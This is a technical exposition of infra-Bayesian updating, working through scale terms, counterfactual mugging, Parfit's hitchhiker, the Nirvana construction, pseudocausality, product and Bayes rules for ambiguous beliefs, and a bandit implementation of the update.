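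This example also shows why the maximum is necessary in the best case. Without it, the best case would be 0.75, and the scale term would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which here equals the probability of heads. Paying would still correctly rank above refusing, with values of 0.9 and 0.5. But a payer who received 1 after heads would have an updated value of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, which is above the top of the scale.

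The scale terms here are non-additive even though every probability is known. The agent makes no choice on tails, so the off-history policy for "tails" specifies whether it would pay. If it would pay, a payoff of 1 on tails gives a value of 0.7 and a payoff of 0 gives 0.2. If it would refuse, the values are 0.75 and 0.25. The scale term of "tails" is the difference, 0.5 in both cases. The scale terms of "heads, asked" and "tails" therefore add up to 1.25, although exactly one of the two must happen.

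The extra 0.25 is the difference that the agent's answer on heads makes to its expected payoff from tails. It shrinks when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the prediction is right with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. A payer then gets 1 on tails with probability q and 0.5 otherwise, and a refuser gets 0.5 with probability q and 1 otherwise. The same steps give

| | Formula | q = 1/2 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
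|---|---|---|---|---|
| paying, in advance | 0.45 + 0.25q | 0.575 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| refusing, in advance | 0.75 − 0.25q | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| scale term of "heads, asked" | 0.25 + 0.5q | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

At q = 1/2, the prediction is a guess, so the reward on tails no longer depends on the policy, and the scale term is the probability of heads. The table also shows that paying is better once the predictor is right a little more than 60% of the time. This answers the objection to such thought experiments that nobody could build a perfect predictor, because an agent could run the predictor on itself and do the opposite.

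### Parfit's hitchhiker

In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent would do, but in Parfit's hitchhiker the agent's policy affects the chance of reaching the history at all. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and takes it to the city if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. When a reader of Kosoy and Appel's early posts asked how the theory handles this case, the answer assumed that an agent that would pay reaches the city with probability 0.99 and one that would refuse reaches it with probability 0.01. The payoff is 0 for staying in the desert, 0.4 for reaching the city and paying the driver, and 0.5 for reaching the city and keeping the money.

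In advance, paying is worth 0.99 · 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005. Suppose the agent then reaches the city. If arrival is worth 1, a payer expects 0.99 and a refuser expects 0.01, so the best case is 0.99. If arrival is worth 0, both expect 0. The scale term is therefore 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, whichever policy the agent is judging. After the update, paying is worth 0.396/0.99 = 0.4 and refusing is worth 0.005/0.99, or about 0.005.

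Conditioning each policy on arrival would divide the payer's value by 0.99 and the refuser's by 0.01. This gives 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for refusing, so the agent would keep the money. With the shared divisor, a refuser's mass in the city is 1/99. Although the agent knows it is in the city, it still penalizes refusing because a refuser would probably have stayed in the desert.

The payoff in the desert affects the choice but not the scale term. If the desert pays d, with d between 0 and 1, paying the driver gives both the best case, 0.99 + 0.01d, and the worst case, 0.01d, so the difference is always 0.99. In advance, paying is worth 0.396 + 0.01d and refusing is worth 0.005 + 0.99d, so the agent pays as long as d is below about 0.4. Above that, being left in the desert is no worse than being rescued and paying.

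With a perfect predictor, a refuser never reaches the city. Bayes' rule is undefined for a refuser in the city because it would require dividing by 0. The scale term, however, is 1 because its best case is the payer, and the updated values are 0.4 for paying and 0 for refusing. The update can therefore be defined even when a history is impossible under one of the policies the agent is considering.

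### Nirvana

Both thought experiments used a map from policies directly to their results. Many methods for learning and planning instead need environments that respond to the agent's actions one at a time. One of Diffractor and Vanessa's aims was to express problems with predictors in this form. This is difficult because a predictor reacts to what the agent would do, whereas an ordinary environment reacts to what the agent does.

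The solution uses one ordinary environment for each possible prediction. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it observes Nirvana, a special observation that ends the history and counts as infinite reward. Murphy therefore avoids every environment in which the agent has a chance of Nirvana, which leaves only the environment with the correct prediction.

For counterfactual mugging, this takes two environments. In the first, the agent is predicted to pay, so tails yields 1, and refusing on heads leads to Nirvana. In the second, the agent is predicted to refuse, so tails yields 0.5, and paying on heads leads to Nirvana. An agent that pays expects 0.7 in the first environment and has a 50% chance of Nirvana in the second, so Murphy chooses the first, and paying is worth 0.7. If the agent refuses, Murphy chooses the second, and refusing is worth 0.5. Both values match those of the original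 map.

The update adds the expected payoff outside the history to the guaranteed payoff b, so any chance of Nirvana's infinite reward there would make b infinite, and a pair with an infinite b is not an a-measure. Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent's plan was to pay on heads. In the second environment, that plan would have had a 50% chance of Nirvana on heads. Kosoy and Appel's update therefore begins by discarding every a-measure that gives Nirvana any probability outside the history. *Proofs Section 2 3 Updates Decision Theory* explains that Murphy would never choose such a measure, so discarding it does not change the worst case. After tails, only the first environment remains. The update adds its expected payoff from heads, 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2, to b, and "tails" gets the scale term of 0.5 found above. Nirvana after the history can stay, because the update does not add that reward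 to b.

The method works only if a false prediction has some chance of being exposed. In counterfactual mugging that chance is 50%, because the coin lands heads half the time whatever the prediction was. In the hitchhiker problem, it is only 1% if the driver wrongly predicts a refusal. An infinite reward makes even 1% enough to deter Murphy. But if the Nirvana reward is only 1, a payer whom the driver takes for a refuser expects 0.01 · 1 = 0.01. That is less than the 0.396 expected from a correct prediction, so Murphy chooses the false one. Paying is then worth 0.01 and refusing 0.005. The agent still pays, but it undervalues paying by a factor of about 40.

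Even the infinite reward doesn't help if the driver is perfect. If he predicts a refusal, the agent is certain to stay in the desert and can never prove him wrong. Murphy can therefore choose this environment whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, so both policies are worth 0. The original map avoids this problem because a payer always reaches the city.

Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, if Murphy can choose an a-measure under one policy, and a second policy could also produce every history to which that a-measure gives weight, then he must be able to choose it under the second policy too. The map for the perfect driver violates this. A refuser certainly stays in the desert, and a payer could produce the same history, because an agent left in the desert never acts in the city, but the map for a payer does not include that history. Counterfactual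 mugging and the standard form of Newcomb's problem are pseudocausal. If the agent can see what is in Newcomb's box before choosing, the problem is pseudocausal only if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. To handle perfect predictors, one can keep the map from policies to results, or mark some instances of Nirvana as possible even though their probability is 0, so that Murphy avoids those instances too.

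These calculations take the correct hypothesis as given, as Kosoy and Appel point out, so they don't show how an agent would discover that it faces a predictor. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an overview of a later series of posts, describes an approach in which the agent meets the same problem repeatedly. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives the details for several versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. It replaces probability distributions with contributions, whose total probability may be less than 1. The agent minimises its expected loss, so missing probability adds no loss and has the same effect as the best possible outcome, much like Nirvana. A theorem shows that good performance in this model carries over to the original problem if that problem is pseudocausal. The theorem doesn't cover the perfect transparent predictor, which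 is not pseudocausal.

### Updating without a divisor

In later work, Kosoy and Appel use only the raw update, without the shift and the division. One reason is that they often update a belief on several overlapping pieces of information and then pool the results, for example to recover the original belief. If each update has its own scale term, the results no longer combine correctly. With raw updates, the agent can pool first and then, optionally, rescale everything once at the end. Collective normalisation does the same for policies.

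Kosoy and Appel also distinguish between updating on a history and updating on the agent's own choice. For a history, g remains the agent's actual payoff function, so what the agent would have received elsewhere still counts. But when the agent asks what would happen if it took a certain action, it no longer cares what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, so they set the payoff to 1 wherever the agent acts differently. Outcomes that contradict the agent's choice then have the highest possible payoff, as in the Nirvana method, but here this results from the update and requires no special observation. A payoff of 1 can also go into b, so the update no longer has to discard anything. The drawback is the same as in the hitchhiker problem, where a reward of 1 was too small to deter Murphy from a false prediction that rarely comes to light.

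The cosmic ray problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, shows what difference the division can make. The agent gets 0.4 for going left and 0.5 for going right. Cosmic rays may strike it and reverse its decision, in which case it gets 0. The agent is 99.9% sure it will go left, and it thinks that if it goes right, cosmic rays will be the cause. It therefore expects 0 given that it goes right, so it goes left and confirms its own prediction.

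With the raw update and an outside payoff of 1, going left is worth 0.999 · 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 · 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, so the agent goes right. If the agent shifted and divided each value separately, the divisors would be 0.999 for left and 0.001 for right. This would give the conditional expectations, 0.4 and 0, and the agent would go left again.

The raw update gives the better action here, but for a poor reason. Going right scores highly only because the agent considered it unlikely, and the same reasoning would favor a disastrous action that the agent was almost sure not to take. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent should not assign a single probability to its own choice. They instead give it two distributions, one for each intention. If the agent intends to go left, it goes left unharmed with probability 0.999, and cosmic rays send it right with probability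 0.001. If it intends to go right, the directions are swapped.

Going left is now worth the smaller of 0.4006 and 0.999, and going right is worth the smaller of 0.5005 and 0.999, so the agent goes right. Dividing by the scale term would not change the choice, because with these two distributions it is 0.999 for both actions.

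## When the scale term is an ordinary probability

In the three-colour urn, the scale term of "black" ranges from 0 to 2/3 as the outside payoff g changes, but the scale term of "red" is always 1/3. A Bayesian's scale terms never depend on g, because with a single distribution P, the expected payoff outside an event L cancels and leaves P(L). This holds even when g is not between 0 and 1, so a very large gain or loss outside the event changes neither the scale term nor the updated values.

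The same holds for a belief that consists of a single a-measure (m, b) with nonzero mass. The guaranteed payoff b cancels too, the scale term of L is m(L), and normalising turns the pair into an ordinary distribution. An agent therefore differs from a Bayesian only if its belief contains at least two a-measures, neither of which makes the other redundant.

### One ordinary environment

An ordinary environment e gives each observation a probability that depends only on the actions and observations before it. Let the history h consist of the actions a₁ to aₙ and the observations o₁ to oₙ, and write

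q = e(o₁ given a₁) · e(o₂ given a₁o₁a₂) · … · e(oₙ given a₁o₁…aₙ).

The agent's own actions add no factors to this product, because policies in the theory are deterministic and the off-history policy σ takes exactly the actions in h until that history is reached. To randomise, an agent must consult a random number generator, which Diffractor and Vanessa place in the environment. The agent chooses an input and receives random bits, which count as an observation and add their own factor. This setup also covers an agent whose generator is biased or missing.

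The policies that extend σ differ only after h, so they all reach h with the same probability q and have the same expected payoff G from outside h. The best case is q + G, the worst case is G, and the scale term is q.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the earlier machine is type A, which lights the lamp with probability 3/4 on each press of a switch, or type B, which lights it with probability 1/4. Presses are independent given the type. The coin and the two types form one ordinary environment. The lamp lights on the first press with probability 1/2. If it does, type A now has probability 3/4, so the lamp lights on the second press with probability (3/4)(3/4) + (1/4)(1/4) = 5/8. The history "lit twice" therefore has the scale term (1/2)(5/8) = 5/16, whatever the agent planned to do if the lamp stayed dark. Without the coin, a single "lit" had a scale term of 3/4 or 1/4, depending on that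 plan.

### One environment with a predictor

Kosoy and Appel remark that the scale term of a history h recovers the usual notion of probability when there is only one environment. This holds for ordinary environments but can fail for a policy-dependent one. What the agent would do after h may change its payoffs elsewhere, as in counterfactual mugging, where the history "heads, asked" has probability 0.5 but scale term 0.75. It may also change the chance of reaching h, as in the hitchhiker problem, so that h has no single probability for the scale term to equal.

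To see how far the scale term can stray, let q_π be the probability of h under a policy π that extends σ, and let G_π be the expected payoff from outside h under π. Then

P^g(h) = [the highest q_π + G_π] − [the lowest G_π].

This is at least the highest q_π, because the policy that makes h most likely has a G_π at least as large as the lowest G_π. It exceeds the highest q_π by at most the difference between the highest and lowest G_π. In counterfactual mugging, it exceeds the probability of heads by exactly that difference.

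If g is a constant c, then G_π = c(1 − q_π). The best case is c + (1 − c) times the highest q_π, and the worst case is c − c times the highest q_π, so the scale term is the highest q_π for every c. Trying several constants would therefore not reveal the predictor in counterfactual mugging. The scale term of "heads, asked" stays at 0.5 unless g has different values for being rewarded on tails and not being rewarded.

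For some histories, the scale term is an ordinary probability even when there is a predictor. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem takes only the closed box and finds it full, and the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does next. The off-history policy already includes the choice of box, so the agent's later actions cannot affect the chance of reaching this history or the payoffs elsewhere. If the predictor recognises agents that take only the closed box 99% of the time, the history has a scale term of 0.99 for every g.

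### Events on which a credal set agrees

A credal set can also give an event an ordinary scale term. Suppose every member P gives L the same probability p. Raising the payoff inside L from 0 to 1 then raises every member's expected payoff by exactly p:

P(1★g) = P(0★g) + p.

If every member assigns an event probability p, raising the payoff on that event from 0 to 1 adds p to every member's expected payoff, and therefore to the lowest one. So E(1★g) = E(0★g) + p, and the scale term is p for every g, however much the members differ on everything else. For example, under the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, all members assign probability 1 to "the second bit is 0", so that event has a scale term of 1. Their probabilities for "the first bit is 0" range from 0 to 1, so with a constant outside payoff c, its scale term is c.

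For a credal set, only agreed events have this property, because g = 0 gives the lower probability and g = 1 the upper one. The scale terms of agreed events are additive when the events are mutually exclusive. But when two agreed events overlap, the members may disagree about the probability of the overlap. Suppose an agent knows that two coins are each fair but knows nothing about how they are connected, so they might always match or never match. "The first lands heads" and "the second lands heads" both have a scale term of 1/2. "Both land heads" has a probability anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and "at least one lands heads" anywhere from 1/2 to 1. With a constant outside payoff c, the scale terms of these last two events are c/2 and 1/2 + c/2. They sum to 1/2 + c, but modularity requires a sum of 1.

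An agreed probability determines only the divisor in the update. In the coin example from the beginning, COPY and REVERSE HEADS both give heads probability 1/2, so the scale term for "heads" is 1/2 whatever the agent would have earned on tails. The updated belief still depends on those earnings. As before, c is the state in which the answer "heads" pays, and r is the state in which "tails" pays.

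| Planned answer to tails | Scale term of heads | Updated value of f | Better answer to heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 1/2 | the smaller of f(c) + 1/2 and f(r) | "tails" |
| "heads" | 1/2 | the smaller of f(c) and f(r) + 1/2 | "heads" |

The plan matters because the two environments pay different amounts on tails. Updating on "not red" in the urn avoids this problem because the expected payoff from red is g(red)/3 under every member, so it cancels. The updated value of f is therefore the smaller of f(black) and f(yellow) for every g.

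### When all scale terms are independent of g

Under a stronger condition, the agent must be a Bayesian: if every likelihood L has the same scale term for g = 0 as for g = 1, then E is the expectation of a single probability distribution. The proof worked out here uses only the definition of the scale term and the properties of E.

As before, the scale term is E(L) with g = 0 and 1 − E(1 − L) with g = 1. By assumption, these are equal for every L:

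E(L) = 1 − E(1 − L).

E is concave, so the left side is concave in L. Replacing L by 1 − L preserves mixtures, so E(1 − L) is also concave in L, which makes the right side, 1 − E(1 − L), convex. The two sides are equal, so each is both concave and convex. Concavity makes the value of a mixture at least the mixture of the values, and convexity makes it at most that. The two are therefore always equal, and E is affine.

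Because E(0) = 0, mixing a payoff function half and half with 0 halves its value. If f₁ and f₂ are payoff functions whose sum never exceeds 1, half their sum is an equal mixture of the two, so its value is the average of E(f₁) and E(f₂). Doubling gives E(f₁ + f₂) = E(f₁) + E(f₂). With finitely many outcomes, E(f) is then a weighted sum of the payoffs, in which the weight of an outcome is the value of a bet on it. The weights are non-negative by monotonicity and sum to 1 because E(1) = 1, so they are ordinary probabilities. With infinitely many outcomes, the distribution comes from the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about linear functions of continuous functions.

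For a single distribution, g cancels, so if the scale term is the same at g = 0 and g = 1 for every likelihood, it is the same for all outside payoffs. The scale term is therefore independent of the outside payoff for every event, fuzzy ones included, exactly when the belief is precise. This result applies to a fixed belief about outcomes and does not carry over to histories, because the scale term in counterfactual mugging is the same for every constant.

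The proof depends on concavity, which reflects the agent's pessimism. Suppose an agent rates each payoff function by the average of its worst and best expected payoffs. The best expected payoff of L is 1 minus the worst expected payoff of 1 − L, so these ratings satisfy E(L) = 1 − E(1 − L) for every L and every credal set. But they need not be additive. Under total ignorance over three outcomes, the ratings of the three bets again sum to 3/2.

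The proof also needs likelihoods, because sharp events are not enough. Consider an agent with a single distribution P that values a payoff x at u(x) = 2x − x², so that

E(f) = P(u(f)).

The function u is concave and rises from 0 to 1, so E satisfies all the conditions for an infradistribution. For a sharp event, each outcome's payoff comes from either f or g. The part from g cancels, so the scale term is P(L) for every g. But the scale term does depend on g when L is 1/2 everywhere, as for a report that depends only on the toss of a fair coin. It is u(1/2) = 3/4 when g = 0, and 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 when g = 1. This happens because the glued function replaces the toss with its expected payoff of 1/2, and this agent values a sure 1/2 more than an even chance of 1. For credal sets, checking sharp events is enough, because if the lower and upper probabilities of every event coincide, the set has only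 one member.

### Why one sum of 1 proves little

It is tempting to test for a precise belief by adding up the scale terms over one partition, that is, over exclusive events that together cover all outcomes. For a credal set, a suitable constant outside payoff makes this sum 1 for any finite partition. Let s be the sum of the lower probabilities and S the sum of the upper ones. With a constant c, the scale terms sum to (1 − c)s + cS. Because s is at most 1 and S is at least 1, the sum passes through 1 as c rises from 0 to 1. If the members disagree about some event in the partition, this happens at exactly

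c = (1 − s) / (S − s).

For the urn's three colours, this gives c = 1/2, where the scale terms happened to sum to 1. For total ignorance over three outcomes x, y and z, s is 0 and S is 3, so c = 1/3. Each outcome then has a scale term of 1/3, as under a uniform distribution. But "x or y" also has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, so its scale term is 1/3, not the 2/3 that additivity would require. If the outcomes are divided into "x or y" and z, the scale terms sum to 1 only when c = 1/2, so no single constant works for both partitions.

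Even if the scale terms of a partition sum to 1 for every g, a coarse partition can leave some probabilities undetermined. "Red" and "not red" always have scale terms of 1/3 and 2/3, while the proportion of black balls remains unknown. For a credal set, the scale terms at g = 0 are lower probabilities. If they sum to 1 over a partition, no member of the set can give any of the partition's events more than its lower probability, because the member's own probabilities also sum to 1. All members therefore agree on these events, and if each event is a single outcome, the set contains just one distribution. Beliefs that are not crisp can have scale terms that sum to 1 over the single outcomes without being an ordinary probability distribution. The agent that values payoffs by u has such scale terms for every g, but it values a sure payoff of 1/2 at 3/4, whereas an ordinary expectation would be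 1/2.

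## Multiplying scale terms and weighing hypotheses

The scale terms of exclusive events need not add up, but the scale terms of successive observations multiply just as probabilities do. A version of Bayes' theorem also survives, with scale terms in place of likelihoods. Both laws come from one identity, which is the update formula multiplied by its divisor:

E(f★g) = E(0★g) + P^g(L) · (updated value of f).

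The value of a complete plan is therefore what it would be worth if its payoffs inside L were all 0, plus the scale term times the updated value of its payoffs inside L. For an ordinary probability distribution, this is the rule that the expected payoff equals the contribution from outside L plus P(L) times the expected payoff given L. When the scale term is 0, the updated value is undefined, but all plans with the same payoffs outside L are then worth E(0★g), so the last term is taken to be 0.

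For an ambiguous belief, the two terms don't separate the payoffs outside L from those inside it. In the three-colour urn with the report "not yellow", if yellow pays 1/2, a plan that pays 1 on red and on black is worth 2/3. Its worst case is the urn without black balls, where red and yellow each contribute 1/3. Yet E(0★g) is 0, because a plan that pays only on yellow has its worst case in the urn without yellow balls. The identity thus assigns the whole 2/3 to "not yellow", although half of it comes from yellow balls.

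The identity also holds for histories. If σ is the off-history policy and π is what the agent does after the history h, the complete policy is worth E_σ(0★g) plus P^g(h) times the updated value of π. Neither E_σ(0★g) nor P^g(h) depends on π. This formula recovered the values 0.7 and 0.5 from the updated values in counterfactual mugging.

### The product rule

Suppose the agent learns L and later learns M, and uses the same outside payoff g both times. Compare two plans. One pays 1 if L and M both happen, the other pays 0 in that case, and both pay g otherwise. The difference between their values is the scale term of "L and M". By the identity, it is also P^g(L) times the difference between their values after the update on L, and that difference is the scale term of M under the updated belief. Hence

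P^g(L and M) = P^g(L) · P^g(M after L).

The order in which the agent receives its information makes no difference. In the urn, "not yellow" and "not red" together leave only black. Suppose red and yellow both pay 1. If the agent updates on "not yellow" first, the scale term is 1 for that update and 2/3 for the later update on "not red". In the opposite order, the scale terms are 2/3 and then 1. Both products equal 2/3, the scale term of "black" for this outside payoff. The final beliefs agree too, because gluing a plan to g outside M and then outside L is the same as gluing it to g outside "L and M".

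The rule covers likelihoods if the two observations are independent given the true outcome, since their likelihoods then multiply. The unreliable reporter called a yellow ball "not yellow" one time in ten, and with g = 0 the report had a scale term of 2/5. If another reporter with the same error rate agrees, the two reports have a joint likelihood of 1/100 on yellow and a scale term of 1/3 + (2/3)(1/100) = 0.34. After the first report, the second therefore has a scale term of 0.34/0.4 = 0.85.

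An agent may also change its outside payoff from g to g′ between the updates. The two updates still amount to a single one, whose outside payoff at each outcome x is a weighted average of g(x) and g′(x). The weight on g(x) is proportional to 1 − L(x), the probability that x fails to produce the first observation. The weight on g′(x) is proportional to L(x)(1 − M(x)), the probability that x produces the first observation but not the second. If both likelihoods are 1/2, for example, these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, so the outside payoff is (2/3)g(x) + (1/3)g′(x). For sharp events, the outside payoff is g outside L and g′ on the part of L outside M.

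Repeated observations show how far the resemblance to probability extends. In this example, the machine's lamp lights on each press with probability 3/4 if the machine is type A and 1/4 if it is type B, and the agent gets c if the lamp ever stays dark.

| Observation | c = 0 | c = 1/2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit on the first press | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| lit on the second press, after the first | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
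| lit on both presses | 1/16 | 5/16 | 9/16 |

The scale term of n lit presses in a row is (1 − c)(1/4)ⁿ + c(3/4)ⁿ, which is the probability a Bayesian would assign to the run if their prior probability for type A were c. When c is strictly between 0 and 1, the factor for the next lit press rises towards 3/4 as the run continues, as it would for someone learning that the machine is type A. When c is 0 or 1, the factor stays constant. The formula is the same for a run of dark presses, but the matching Bayesian would then give prior probability c to type B, so a single prior fits both runs only if c = 1/2.

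For histories, let k be a continuation of h. The product rule becomes

P^g(h followed by k) = P^g(h) · P^g(k after h).

The left side needs a fuller off-history policy than P^g(h) does, because it must also specify what the agent does after h if something other than k follows. The updated belief is normalised, so the last factor is at most 1. Extending a history therefore never raises its scale term, even when there is a predictor. Updating one step at a time also gives the same belief as updating once on the whole history.

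### Scale terms as likelihoods

Now suppose the agent has several hypotheses and a weight for each. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, its value for an option is the weighted average

E(f) = w₁E₁(f) + w₂E₂(f) + …

Replace f by f★g and apply the identity to every hypothesis separately. The terms without f add up to E(0★g), and the shift removes them. What remains is the sum of wᵢ · Pᵢ^g(L) · (f updated under hypothesis i). Setting f to 1 gives the divisor, so the scale term of the mixture is the weighted average of the scale terms. After the update, each hypothesis has the weight

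wᵢ · Pᵢ^g(L) / [w₁ · P₁^g(L) + w₂ · P₂^g(L) + …].

This is Bayes' theorem with the scale term as the likelihood, whether or not the weights should be called probabilities. Kosoy and Appel prove it for arbitrary infradistributions, including mixtures of infinitely many, as long as the mixture's scale term is not 0.

For example, suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 each to the urn with the unknown mix of black and yellow and to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour. The report is "not yellow". The scale term for the equal urn is 2/3 for every g, but for the ambiguous urn it depends on what yellow would have paid.

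| Payoff on yellow | Scale term, ambiguous urn | Scale term, equal urn | New weight of ambiguous urn | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

The same report can lower the ambiguous urn's weight, leave it unchanged, or raise it. The weight must stay between 1/3 and 3/5, because every scale term of a credal set is the probability of the event under some member. A Bayesian would arrive at 1/3 if sure that the ambiguous urn held no black balls, and at 3/5 if sure that it held no yellow balls.

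The choice of g can still matter after many observations, whereas a Bayesian's prior often matters less as data accumulates. Suppose someone draws ten times, putting the ball back each time, and never draws a yellow one. If g = 0, meaning the agent gets nothing whenever a yellow ball turns up, the scale terms are (1/3)¹⁰ for the ambiguous urn and (2/3)¹⁰ for the other, and the ambiguous urn is left with a weight of 1/1025. If g = 1, the scale terms are 1 and (2/3)¹⁰, and the ambiguous urn has a weight of 0.98. The two agents therefore reach opposite conclusions about which urn they face from the same ten draws. With g = 0, the agent in effect judges the ambiguous urn by the composition that predicted the draws worst.

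All of this requires the agent to have weights for the two urns. Without them, its value for an option is the smaller of E₁ and E₂. This minimum can't be written as a sum of one term per urn, so no formula of this kind gives each urn its own posterior weight.

### Hypotheses that drop out

A hypothesis with a scale term of 0 has no updated value of its own, but it causes no problem in a mixture. Every option inside L is worth the same under that hypothesis, so it contributes a constant, which the shift removes. The hypothesis gets a weight of 0, and the agent updates on the others. Kosoy and Appel count this as a practical advantage, because an agent with a broad prior can continue as long as its choices still matter under at least one hypothesis.

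But a hypothesis can drop out without being refuted by the observation. Suppose the ball is black, and red and yellow would have paid nothing. The ambiguous urn may make black twice as likely as the equal urn does, but it may also contain no black balls, so its scale term is 0. A single black ball therefore makes the agent certain of the equal urn. The ambiguous urn's weight then stays at 0, so if draws continue and the payoff stays 0 whenever another colour appears, the agent will value a bet on black in the next draw at 1/3 even after a hundred black balls in a row.

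Ruling out the urn without black balls does not prevent this. If the ambiguous urn contains at least one black ball, its scale term for n black balls is (1/90)ⁿ, compared with (1/3)ⁿ for the equal urn, so its weight still shrinks with every draw. A small outside payoff works better. If the agent gets 0.01 when any drawn ball is not black, the original ambiguous urn has a scale term of 0.01 · (2/3)ⁿ for n black balls, and its weight is 0.02 after one black ball and 0.91 after ten.

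### When the policy affects the observation

For a history h, the scale term takes the best case over everything the agent might do afterwards. The best policy can differ between hypotheses, and when it does, the scale terms no longer average.

The hitchhiker in the desert might meet either of two drivers. One prefers passengers who will pay him in the city, so a payer reaches it with probability 0.9 and a refuser with probability 0.1. With the other driver, these probabilities are reversed. Staying in the desert has utility 0. For each driver alone, reaching the city has a scale term of 0.9, because the best policy for that driver gets there with probability 0.9. If the agent gives the drivers equal weight, a payer and a refuser both reach the city with probability 0.5, so the scale term of the mixture is 0.5, whereas the average of the separate terms is 0.9.

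The scale term of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the separate terms, because no single policy can do better on average than using the best policy for each hypothesis, or worse than using the worst.

The usual formula leaves the updated mixture with the wrong scale. Each driver keeps a weight of 1/2. With the first driver, a payer in the city has mass 0.9/0.9 = 1 and a refuser has mass 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. With the contrary driver, these masses are swapped. The average mass is 5/9 for both policies, so a sure payoff of 1 in the city is worth only 5/9. Kosoy and Appel's version of the theorem for histories adds a final shift and division, which here divides by 5/9, the ratio of 0.5 to 0.9. The prior may need the same correction before the update, since a mixture of normalised hypotheses need not be normalised. These corrections are the same for every policy, so they don't change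 the ranking.

The weights are also harder to interpret than a Bayesian's. If the contrary driver is replaced by an indifferent one, who takes everybody to the city with probability 0.5, the scale terms are 0.9 and 0.5, and the driver who prefers payers gets a weight of 9/14. A Bayesian who plans to pay would give him the same weight, but one who plans to refuse would compare 0.1 with 0.5 and give him only 1/6. The infra-Bayesian agent uses 9/14 for both policies, and the masses account for the difference. A refuser has mass 1/9 with the first driver and mass 1 with the indifferent one. Multiplying the weights by these masses gives 1/14 and 5/14, which is the same 1 to 5 ratio that the refusing Bayesian gets. The chance that the agent faces a particular driver therefore depends on both the weight and the mass.

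The theorem requires at least one hypothesis to have an updated version that is well defined and nontrivial, which means that under some policy a constant payoff of 1 is worth more than a constant payoff of 0. A positive scale term guarantees this for an event, but not for a history. For example, suppose a predictor pays 1 to agents who would hand over money if asked and 0 to those who would refuse, but never actually asks. The history "asked" is impossible, yet its scale term is 1, because an agent who would pay is guaranteed 1 and an agent who would refuse is guaranteed 0. After the update, these guaranteed payoffs remain, but there is no mass under either policy. What the agent would receive after being asked therefore makes no difference, so the updated hypothesis is trivial.

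An equal mixture of this hypothesis and its opposite, in which the predictor rewards refusers, gives both policies a value of 1/2 whatever happens after "asked". The best and worst cases are then equal, so the update is undefined, even though each hypothesis had a scale term of 1. Including one nontrivial hypothesis would prevent this, because its gap between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0 would still contribute to the average. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the two original hypotheses had weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two policies would have values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent could still normalise.

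Kosoy and Appel also prove a result about learning that does not involve the posterior weights. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that hypothesis. Suppose that, as the agent becomes more patient, some sequence of policies brings the regret down to 0 under every hypothesis on a countable list. Then a policy that is optimal for a prior with positive weights on the list also brings each regret down to 0. Its weighted average regret is no greater than that of the given sequence, so this average tends to 0. Each hypothesis contributes its own regret times a fixed positive weight to the average, so each regret must tend to 0 as well. The result does not guarantee that the posterior weights settle on a true hypothesis.

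### Two priors for a lost phone

The person looking for a phone in a dark room had two priors for its position but no weights on them. If the priors had weights, g would cancel and the blinking light would have only its Bayesian effect.

The informal post that introduced this example reports that, in its simulation with g = 1, the updates become extremely sensitive to outliers. It suggests that this cautious strategy may suit dangerous domains, where rare events can be catastrophic, but warns that noise might badly distort the updates.

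The wrong divisor in the post's footnote may account for part of this sensitivity. Suppose the light is an outlier for one prior, which gives it probability 0.005, while a second prior gives it 0.5. With g = 1, the first prior should end up with b = 0.99, but the footnote's divisor would give 99. That value of b would grow without limit as the light became less likely under the first prior, whereas b never exceeds 1 under the correct formula.

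The agent is sensitive to outliers at g = 0, where the better predictor loses influence. With these probabilities, the better predictor affects an option's value only if the option's expected utility under it is less than a hundredth of that under the other prior. One stray reflection could therefore leave the agent acting on the prior that gave that reflection almost no probability.

### A working agent

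Aryal and colleagues implemented the update in a program and tested it in May 2026 on problems in which the same choice recurs and the agent's actions don't change the state of the world. At every step, the program computes the worst-case expected payoff of each policy on a finite list, including randomised ones, and picks the best. It samples an action from that policy, observes the result and updates. To do this, it applies the raw update, with the agent's return function as the outside payoff, and then normalises. The paper gives no separate formula for the divisor, but normalising amounts to dividing by the scale term.

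The simplest test checked that the program reduces to a Bayesian one. The task was a two-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses between two levers and each lever gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. When the infra-Bayesian agent's belief was a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent's prior, the two agents behaved identically in all four environments tested. This is expected because g cancels for a single a-measure.

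In another bandit, the chances of a reward could change at every step, perhaps adversarially, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one corner of the permitted range. Arm 1 is better in only one corner, where it gives a reward with probability 0.7 and arm 2 does so with probability 0.4. As Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. Neither kind of agent learns anything here, so the test demonstrates the maxmin rule but not the update.

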